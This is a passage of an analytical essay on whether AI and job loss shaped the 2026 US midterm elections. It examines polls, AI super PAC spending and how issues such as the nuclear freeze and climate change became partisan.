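In the spatial model, all of these polls can be accurate. A voter might give 35 per cent of her attention to the cost of living, 25 per cent to corruption, 15 per cent each to Iran and immigration, and 10 per cent to AI. She would not name AI as her top issue, but she might well call it a major factor. A weight of 0.10 was enough to decide the vote in the earlier worked example, but only because the parties there were far apart. Newsweek's scorecard placed the parties close together on jobs, and at that distance even a weight several times larger would decide few votes.

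Even very small shares can be large compared with the past. Just under 1 per cent of respondents chose AI or data centres in the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, but the subject still ranked above crime, gun policy and racism. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll it ranked above education. Hashim and colleagues point out that it had affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election.

### What earlier polls had found

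Well before the election, the Pew Research Center asked people which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of registered voters named an economic issue, about half of them the cost of living. Another 9 per cent named government ethics and 7 per cent immigration. The smallest share on Pew's published list was 4 per cent, and no answer about AI reached it. This is a useful check on the other polls because people could mention AI without calling it a problem or explaining a vote. However, some of the 7 per cent who answered "general economy" may have had their jobs in mind.

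In the same July survey, 3,554 adults said which party they agreed with on twelve subjects. On AI, 22 per cent said the Democrats, 23 per cent the Republicans and 51 per cent neither. No more than a third said neither on any other subject. Curi also cites an AP-NORC poll in which Americans were unsure which party to trust on AI, and interprets the Democratic lead in Tomorrow Together's four districts as a shift since then. That may be right, but Workbench asked who would hold AI executives accountable, which is a friendlier question for Democrats than which party people agree with, and a Democratic group paid for the poll.

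*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a March 2026 poll of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. In the poll, 79 per cent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and the same share worried that young people would find fewer jobs. Only 56 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. General worry about jobs exceeded personal worry, as it did in Ladreit's experiment.

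Even 56 per cent is too high. In the same poll, only 52 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year *for any reason*. That includes losing a job to AI, so the first figure can't logically exceed the second. With more than 6,000 respondents, chance would not normally produce a 4-point gap. Naming AI seems to have brought a vivid story to mind and made job loss feel more likely. Any poll that asks people to rate their fear of AI probably has this problem, including the ones that find very large majorities.

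Blue Rose also asked people to choose among three government responses. Of those polled, 54 per cent wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs for displaced workers, 17 per cent wanted it to give people money directly, and 15 per cent wanted it to stay out. The low support for direct payments is discouraging for any candidate who plans to repeat Yang's campaign. When the poll set help for displaced workers against incentives for technology companies, respondents preferred help by 58 per cent to 20, and even Trump voters preferred it by 50 to 24. But the poll described the incentives as letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US", which probably made that option less popular.

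The firm used its results to write a campaign video, which begins by warning that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. It then promises everyone who loses work to AI a new job, an income protected up to \$250,000, health care and their home, at the expense of corporations and billionaires. In experiments on more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026, those with populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

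No prominent candidate seems to have run on anything so sweeping, and the test results are a poor guide to how such a campaign would have done. Viewers saw the video once, in a survey, with no opponent to ask where the 75 per cent came from or what the guarantee would cost. Valls did ask Hamon about cost, and the question dominated the rest of the French primary. The effect of Battiston's speeches on opinion also disappeared within about two months. And since the video combines a frightening forecast with free health care and a guaranteed job, it may have succeeded more because of those promises than because of AI.

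### What the super PACs bought

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending \$72.3 million on the 2026 elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) takes this figure from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Of that total, \$27.9 million came from the side that wants light regulation and \$44.4 million from groups that want more. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives \$79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Roughly a third of the money had gone into the Manhattan primary.

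The groups have cited much larger sums. Leading the Future started with about \$100 million and finished with just over \$20 million, and Public First Action said in the summer that it had raised \$80 million. The trackers count only what committees report spending for or against particular candidates, so they leave out salaries, general advertising about AI and money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Further reports were due on 3 December.

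Both sides can cite an impressive record in these races. Gage credits two pro-regulation groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, with defeating all 11 of their targets. Both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so there were only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. If each had an 80 per cent chance of losing regardless of spending, and the races were independent, all ten would lose about one time in nine. Races in a landslide are not independent, because the same national mood pushes every close race in the same direction, which makes ten defeats more likely. But a Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

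Sorting the candidates by party shows that their views on AI mattered little. The table covers the general-election races in which Gage names the candidate a group supported. It leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future had most of its wins.

| Who backed them | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network, for stronger rules | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future network, for lighter rules | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
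| Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group | none | 0 won, 3 lost |

All five Democrats won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost. One of the five Republicans whom Public First backed won, compared with none of the six whom industry-aligned groups backed, a difference too small to mean anything. The two networks opposed each other in one Florida district, where Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. If AI positions had decided that race, the result would be a victory for light regulation, though most commentators that night were announcing a defeat for it.

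In an ordinary year, a super PAC can also achieve a high win rate by backing likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose spokesman claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its \$154.5 million supported candidates who lost. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, according to Stan. Such spending may still be good value if grateful members of Congress remember it, but a high win rate can't show that voters agree with the industry.

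Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other in November, with its super PACs putting \$4.8 million into supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living, won the seat. In this race at least, the industry's money gave the Democrat something to campaign on, as it had given Bores, though Democrats also won in unlikely places that night without it.

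Newsweek also reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had recorded by the next day had scored as AI boosters. Interpreting that figure requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 80 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters, a random 15 would include about 12 on average.

### An AI election?

Several publications wrote that AI had some influence on the result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that voter opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Another version of the article's headline called the midterms AI's first big election. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

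Writing in Transformer the morning after the election, Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A few days before the election, he had predicted that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI. Neither the industry nor its critics liked this argument much. Safety groups were insisting that AI would move votes, while industry groups said the safety groups were preparing to take credit for wins they had not earned.

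Hashim is probably right about votes. Trump's approval stood at 34 per cent in Pew's July survey, and 42 per cent of registered voters said they would be voting against him. The cost of living, corruption and a war all ranked ahead of AI in the exit poll, so Democrats did not need the issue to win. If 3 per cent of voters chose purely on AI, two-thirds of them voted Democratic, and they would otherwise have split evenly, AI would have added one point to the Democratic lead, less than the roughly five points by which Sherrod Brown beat Husted in Ohio.

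Campaigns behaved as though the subject mattered. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics on which Democrats spent advertising money, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime, according to an analysis that Hashim and colleagues cite. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes another analysis, which found that Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres. The House Democrats' campaign committee also mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of its "redbox" messages for key races. A redbox is a passage on a public web page that tells friendly super PACs what to say without any private contact. The committee's choice suggests that its strategists thought the subject would help their candidates, although strategists can misjudge what works.

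Democrats who campaigned against data centres may have misjudged the issue. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centres were performing badly, and Reason notes that Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason argues that the issue no longer set Democrats apart because Republicans had also turned against data centres. CBS News's exit poll supports this explanation, since 62 per cent of Republican voters and 87 per cent of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community. Democrats may instead have used the issue mainly in harder races, where they would have done worse regardless of their message.

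Brad Carson of Public First makes a better case that small numbers of voters matter. He thinks politics consists of "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI with guns and abortion, which have swung elections even though most voters have never ranked them among their top five issues. The comparison works only if AI voters are as loyal to their issue as people who vote on guns. Opponents of gun control have voted on that one issue for decades, but most of the people who chose AI in October 2026 had never done so before.

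On the definition used here, data centres came close to being an electoral issue in 2026, because congressional parties differed over them and some voters probably acted on it. AI job loss did not come close. The parties had similar records on it, the advertisements were mostly about bills, tax breaks and the power of technology companies, and exit pollsters did not ask about jobs and AI together. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI touched subjects that did decide votes, including the economy and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. Fear for jobs may have affected votes indirectly through such subjects. For example, a father worried that his daughter can't find work might have told exit pollsters that the cost of living decided his vote.

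The election will still affect AI policy. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, although almost none had based their vote on AI. Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails for AI in the midterms and that the party can't wait until 2028 to provide them. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law on the most powerful models within months, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption than in an earlier bill that Trahan wrote with a Republican colleague. He thinks strict liability for developers and a moratorium on data centres have become possible too, but none of these measures would help people who lose their jobs to AI.

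## Distant risks and party cues: the nuclear freeze, climate change and AI

The law Hashim expects from the new Congress would deal mainly with catastrophic AI risk, a danger no voter has yet lived through. Campaigners have asked Americans to vote on such dangers before. In the autumn of 1982 millions voted to halt the nuclear arms race, and two years later the country re-elected Ronald Reagan, who had fought the idea, in a landslide. On climate change, by contrast, Republicans have grown much more sceptical since the 1990s, and national policy now depends heavily on which party is in power.

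### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg published a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking for an American halt, and Forsberg told them most of the public would agree if the Soviets had to stop too, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

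Local activists put the question to voters in western Massachusetts that November, and the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, adds that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Ronald Reagan carried on the same day, though he was promising a bigger arsenal. In a town that gave 55 per cent to each, at least one voter in ten chose both, so support for the freeze did not decide those people's vote for president.

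Fear of war grew after Reagan took office and members of his administration talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Nearly a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. Ten states then held referendums on a freeze, Wisconsin in September and nine others in November, and only Arizona voted no. The freeze won 66 per cent of the vote in New Jersey, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, and 52 per cent in California, Reagan's home state, where he had campaigned against it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, puts the national total at 18 million votes, about 60 per cent of them for the freeze.

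Polls had suggested a wider margin. Five surveys in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against, or 78 per cent of those with an opinion, and surveys in 1982 had found much the same. Some of the gap probably reflects which states voted, but opponents in California also had months to argue that the Soviets would cheat, an argument that poll respondents may never have heard. Support measured in polls about AI will probably fall in a similar way once opponents start to advertise.

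The referendums also had no legal force over the arsenals. New Jersey's could only advise a president who opposed a freeze, whereas a town that bans data centres at least keeps them out.

### What Congress did with it

In August 1982, the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a nuclear freeze resolution with a call for arms reductions, according to *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* in Voteview's online archive of congressional votes. If one member had switched sides, the resulting tie would have defeated the substitute.

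The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, it told American negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze and also to decide "when and how" to achieve one. It let the United States go on modernising its weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's supporters had added a clause cancelling any freeze not followed by arms reductions within a set time. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, wrote that the debate had taken 42 hours over six days and thought the outcome had only symbolic importance.

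Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed the freeze resolution, and the House majority was seven votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The resolution never reached him, because the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40 that October, according to Voteview. In the week after the House vote, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads.

Many members of Congress endorsed the freeze, which was popular, but kept voting for nuclear weapons. Maar thinks this is one of the two main reasons the freeze did not decide the 1984 election. Voters who cared about the issue had difficulty telling real supporters from nominal ones, and in the spatial model a party difference that voters cannot see has no effect.

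Maar's other reason is that Reagan took over the movement's cause. In public he attacked the movement, saying in October 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating its honest supporters. His staff were more careful in private. One aide advised in April 1982 against deriding people whose beliefs might rest on moral conviction. Another thought the administration could win over much of the movement only by adopting the word "freeze". Reagan found a better answer in March 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles, which let him promise an end to nuclear fear without stopping the arms build-up.

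### The freeze in the 1984 election

In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists predicted that the freeze could become a "nuclear right to life movement", whose supporters would punish legislators at the polls. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House saw the freeze movement as a serious threat to the president's re-election. The Democrats included the freeze in their 1984 platform, so by then the parties publicly disagreed about it.

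Reagan won 49 states. In ABC's exit poll, 16 per cent of voters said the freeze had been on their minds, and two-thirds of them chose Walter Mondale, the Democrat, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* (1984). Those Mondale voters made up roughly 11 per cent of the electorate. He won about 41 per cent of the vote overall and about 36 per cent among the other 84 per cent of voters. If the freeze caused that whole difference, it added 5 points to his total. The real figure must be much lower, since many freeze supporters were Democrats who would have backed him regardless. Even if every voter thinking about the freeze had chosen Mondale, he would still have lost by 7 or 8 points.

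Reagan also had voters who cared about nuclear policy. Eighteen per cent of his supporters said his enthusiasm for military strength was crucial to their choice, and they also made up about 11 per cent of the electorate. The two groups were measured with different questions, so their similar size is partly luck, but it shows that counting the intense voters on only one side can mislead. The economy mattered most. Nearly half of voters felt better off than four years earlier, and they chose Reagan by 84 per cent to 15.

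Mondale might have made more of the issue. The Texas Observer (1986) recalled that he pressed it until Reagan announced a coming summit with the Soviets, which removed much of his reason for doing so. But the movement was already shrinking, and press coverage had fallen quickly after 1983. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made it harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow. That November, nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and the White House used the broadcast to argue for its own arms policy. A dramatic event can raise alarm, as Downs expected, without determining which politician benefits.

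The freeze campaign also had an organisational weakness. Campaigners in California spent about \$2 million on advertising, and one activist complained that the money had not built a local network that could send a congressman 100 letters at short notice. Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, blames American government more generally, because power is so divided that protesters can easily find a hearing somewhere, and the hearings use up their energy. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older group to form Peace Action.

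The movement may still have changed policy. Wittner points out that Reagan began saying in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, and that in 1983 he told his secretary of state he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. Other historians credit Reagan's long-standing dislike of the weapons, and the agreements that followed also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The remark to the secretary of state is good evidence that Reagan was thinking about politics, but it cannot show how much politics changed his policy. On the definition used here, the freeze was a small electoral issue, and its influence came mostly from officials' fear that it would become a large one.

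### What moved concern about climate change

The freeze kept its majority support while Reagan was attacking it. Concern about climate change has been far less steady. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming was 26 per cent in 2004, 41 per cent in 2007 and 28 per cent in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. Concern fell after 2007 even though the science had not reversed.

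Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), looked for what had changed public concern. They combined 74 surveys from January 2002 to December 2010 into a single quarterly measure of concern, using a method developed by the political scientist James Stimson. Pollsters word their questions differently, so the method compares each question only with its own earlier results. If the share of people expressing concern rises from 40 to 44 per cent on one question (a tenth) and from 60 to 63 per cent on another (a twentieth), the measure rises by between a twentieth and a tenth.

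They then tested five possible influences: extreme weather, the supply of accurate scientific information, media coverage, cues from political leaders, and campaigning by groups on either side. They also accounted for the state of the economy. Weather had no effect, and scientific information had hardly any. Media coverage mattered, but it mostly followed what politicians were doing and how the economy was performing. According to Scientific American, leading Republicans and Democrats worked together on climate legislation in 2006 and 2007, while Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* was drawing attention to the subject. From 2008, the magazine reports, Republicans in Congress increasingly voted against environmental measures, and unemployment rose.

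These things happened together, so their effects are hard to separate with this method. Nine years give only 36 quarters, and one recession accounts for most of the economic change. Politicians also follow opinion, so some of the Republican votes may have been a response to voters' declining interest. The result on weather has not held up entirely, because weather did make a difference when two of the three researchers extended the series to 2013. The influence of political leaders appeared in both versions, so it is the safer finding.

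### When the other side's leaders give the warning

A politician's warning does not affect all listeners alike. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) concluded that warnings from Democrats had helped make Republicans much more sceptical about climate change. They used nearly 200 polls to measure scepticism yearly from 1986 and quarterly from 2001, and software to count which politicians' messages appeared in the news. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats.

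This contradicts the familiar account that industry-funded doubters misled Republican voters. In an essay for The Breakthrough Institute, Merkley and Stecula argue that even conservative outlets carried a mix of messages, and that Republicans overwhelmingly heard climate warnings from politicians they disliked. The polls alone can't separate the effects of the two parties' messages, since Democrats tend to speak up when Republicans are answering them. So the researchers also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, which supported the same explanation, though people taking an online survey for pay are a poor stand-in for viewers who hear the same politicians for 20 years.

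Brulle and his colleagues found that leaders can raise concern, while Merkley and Stecula found that they can lower it. Both findings can be right if the two parties respond differently to the same leader. Suppose a Democratic senator's speech raises concern by 4 points among Democrats and lowers it by 6 among Republicans, and the parties are the same size. Average concern falls by 1 point and the gap between the parties grows by 10. If a Republican senator gives the same speech beside her, the drop among Republicans may disappear, which would fit the high point of 2007.

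The reaction is not limited to Republicans. *Backlash or reinforcement* compared surveys from around Trump's 2017 inauguration and found that Democrats and independents seemed to become firmer in their climate beliefs, while Republicans barely changed. The reaction also doesn't affect every subject. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more doubtful about climate change but no more doubtful about evolution, which political leaders seldom argue about. Beliefs about evolution presumably come from church and family, and most people have no such source for a view on advanced AI, so politicians have plenty of room to supply one.

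### Four triggers in the state legislatures

American state legislators were still fairly united on AI at the start of the decade. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed all 7,355 of them and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Sixty-five per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, and the parties did not clearly differ on this. Seventy-three per cent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties did differ on method. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, against 38 per cent of Republicans, and support for building up the government's own expertise was 31 points lower among Republicans.

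The response rate was about 2 per cent, so legislators interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. The sample is also too small for fine comparisons. On machines replacing labour, 30 per cent of Democrats (about 13 people) and 18 per cent of Republicans (about 15) thought the risks outweighed the benefits, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers' case studies are more informative about how agreement breaks down. They traced laws in three states through committee hearings and floor votes.

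| State and year | What the law required | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that rates defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews job applicants' video interviews | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers who let AI choose whom to interview | Some Republicans opposed |
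| Colorado, 2021 | Tests for discrimination in insurers' use of data and algorithms | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and schools | Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan. The first is how politicians define the problem. The Idaho bill drew objections when it required proof that the software was free of racial bias, and it passed unanimously after its sponsor reduced it to a transparency requirement. The second is the policy tool. Illinois Republicans accepted a duty to inform applicants, but some rejected a duty to report to the state. The third is who takes part in the debate. In Colorado, insurers opposed civil rights and consumer groups in 2021 and the vote followed party lines, whereas in 2022 six academics testified for the pause and the police were divided. The fourth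 is the area of policy to which legislators attach the issue. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so legislators avoided the usual argument about crime.

The trade group for bail insurers backed Idaho's bill because it wanted rules for risk-rating software, which threatened a business that depends on defendants needing bail. Employers usually lobby against imports while welcoming robots. But when a machine threatens the firm and not only its workers, the owner wants protection too, and Republican legislators listen to owners. Publishers, film studios and any other industry that fears losing customers to AI could lobby for rules on it too.

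The researchers chose only bills that became law, and all of them predate ChatGPT, so the cases can't show how often a trigger kills a proposal or how the parties behave under heavy lobbying. They also suspect that some of the early agreement was shallow, since a notice requirement could win support from a Republican as the most regulation he would accept and from a Democrat as a first step.

Job loss does badly on these four tests. Its remedies are benefits, taxes, union rights and spending, which the parties have fought over for a century. Catastrophic risk looks more promising, since it is a new problem, academics are its best-known advocates, and rules on testing and disclosure are mild. But catastrophic risk quickly becomes partisan if the remedy is a large new government power.

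### Have voters sorted themselves?

In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The parties differ more on other questions. The table draws on that survey, a University of Massachusetts poll of April 2025 described in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025), the survey of 1,330 adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), and the 2026 Axios Harris poll on company reputations, reported by The Washington Times (2026).

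| Question | Democrats (per cent) | Republicans (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2025) | 51 | 50 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity (Massachusetts, 2025) | 60 | 53 |
| Government should regulate AI strictly (Massachusetts, 2025) | 66 | 54 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, 2026) | 77 | 53 |
| Trust the country to regulate AI well (Pew, 2025) | 36 | 54 |
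| Workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI (Annenberg, 2026) | 50 | 32 |
| AI will harm own career and wages (Axios Harris, 2026) | 40 | 32 |
| Opinion of AI has improved in the past year (Axios Harris, 2026) | 35 | 44 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is smallest on general unease and widest on questions about the government. By early 2026, saying that the government had done too little also meant criticising Trump. Democrats did so readily, but most Republicans said it too. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the defeated Democrat, would have handled eight subjects better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight, but still large.

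Eichen and colleagues report no significant difference between parties in support for strict rules after controlling for income, ideology, age and other traits. This is limited reassurance, because ideology and party now overlap so much that controlling for one removes most of the effect of the other. Before these adjustments, the gap between the parties was 12 points.

The worry about jobs may depend partly on who is president, since people tend to be gloomier about the economy when the other party runs it. The Americans in Borwein and colleagues' survey who expected AI to replace workers leaned Republican, the reverse of what the Annenberg figures would suggest. If the group that feels threatened can change parties within a few years, neither party can count on its support. According to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), people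 in the same survey who saw AI as a threat favoured rules to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining.

Opinion of the companies has changed faster. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. For Anthropic, whose products Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using, the gap in 2026 was 1 point. Both results fit the idea that voters judge the companies by their relations with the president. But the gap alone doesn't show which party's opinion changed, and OpenAI also drew criticism for turning towards profit, which would bother Democrats more whoever was in office. The Washington Times wrote that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the 35 per cent whose opinion of AI had improved.

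### Catastrophic risk as a campaign subject

Fifty-six per cent of Americans in the Massachusetts poll, including more than half of each party, expected AI to threaten humanity's future. The figure measures worry, not how many people would vote on that worry. On the same list, an even larger share, 65 per cent, expected AI to spread false information. In the open-ended questions of 2026, few people mentioned AI at all, and the answers did not distinguish concern about catastrophe from concern about electricity bills.

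Pollsters often don't ask about catastrophe. Annenberg's researchers asked about AI's effect on seven areas of life, from medical research to household utility costs, but not about human survival or employment. Their results do suggest that AI differs from nuclear weapons in being useful to many people. Two-thirds of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the previous month, and 57 per cent expected it to help medical research. Nuclear weapons had no comparable everyday use in 1982, so a freeze would not have required voters to give up anything in their own lives.

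Few politicians have put the risk at the centre of their case. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, did so in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities and systems that show listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. The magazine reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) describes a Senate speech in which Sanders again called for the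 full ban.

The bill seems likely to set off at least one of Jacobson's triggers, because a ban and a new federal department go far beyond the disclosure rules that Republicans have accepted. If Merkley and Stecula are right, sponsors like these also put Republican voters off a cause merely by adopting it, so a Republican who feared superintelligence in 2025 might fear it less after hearing about it from Sanders.

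So far Republicans have heard the warning from their own side as well. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal programme that would test for signs that people could lose control of them. That October Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Trump has pushed in the other direction. Attentive Republicans are therefore getting mixed messages, which in Zaller's model should keep their opinions divided.

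### Do jobs draw attention to catastrophe or away from it?

The politicians most worried about AI and jobs also tend to warn of catastrophe. Hawley wrote a bill on AI layoffs as well as the one on testing. Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, a figure his staff produced with the help of ChatGPT. An official who already distrusts the companies about layoffs can easily believe they might be careless about catastrophic risks. The same could be true of voters, in which case anger over jobs would make them more receptive to warnings about those risks.

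Some researchers worried about the opposite problem, that talk of extinction would distract from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. In every case, participants worried more about the immediate problems.

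A candidate can't use the same 30 seconds of advertising for both job loss and catastrophe, though, so the two issues do seem to compete there. Much of the money behind candidates who favoured AI rules in 2026 came from donors who fear catastrophe, yet the advertisements in the House races were about other subjects, presumably because those tested better. Voters asked to name a single top problem also have to choose, so a year of heavy layoffs would probably push catastrophe further down the list even if people feared it as much as before.

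The outcome in Congress may be different. Bills on catastrophic risk are ready to pass and relatively cheap, whereas Mamo could name no robust remedy for job displacement. Anger about jobs and data centres could therefore help produce a law on testing powerful models without noticeably helping the people who were angry about their jobs.

### Is party conflict good for an issue?

Campaigners who want attention for an issue have reason to welcome a fight between the parties over it. Hobolt and de Vries expect an issue to fade from debate when the parties agree on it, and the nuclear freeze fits this pattern, since so many politicians endorsed it that an endorsement stopped meaning anything. The parties have fought over climate change for decades, and no Democratic presidential candidate can now ignore it. Brulle and Jenkins take this side in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, arguing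 that mobilisation resolves political conflicts and that education alone will not raise concern or sustain support for action.

Partisan division makes laws easier to reverse, as happened with climate policy. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate programme in American history without a single Republican vote. In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits, also on party lines. A company planning a factory, or a laboratory planning a model, can't rely on rules that may last only until the next election. Jacobson and colleagues similarly argue for preserving agreement on AI while it exists. They think the opportunity is closing as lobbyists become better organised and legislators move from general principles to strict rules. Distrust of government makes this harder. By 2026, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate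 AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, and Democrats, who want more rules, had less confidence than Republicans.

Which view is right probably depends on the remedy. Help for displaced workers is mostly a matter of taxing and spending, and American parties have usually settled those questions by winning elections. Unemployment insurance is easy to adjust, and the country can survive two years of bad policy on it, so a party fight may be the normal way to get anything done about job loss. But rules to prevent catastrophe have to hold under both parties, and they may also need an agreement with China, much as the freeze needed one with the Soviet Union.

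An arms treaty requires 67 votes in the Senate, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. President Carter signed a nuclear treaty with the Soviets in 1979 but could not get it ratified. Reagan signed one in 1987, five years after accusing the freeze movement of weakening America, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.
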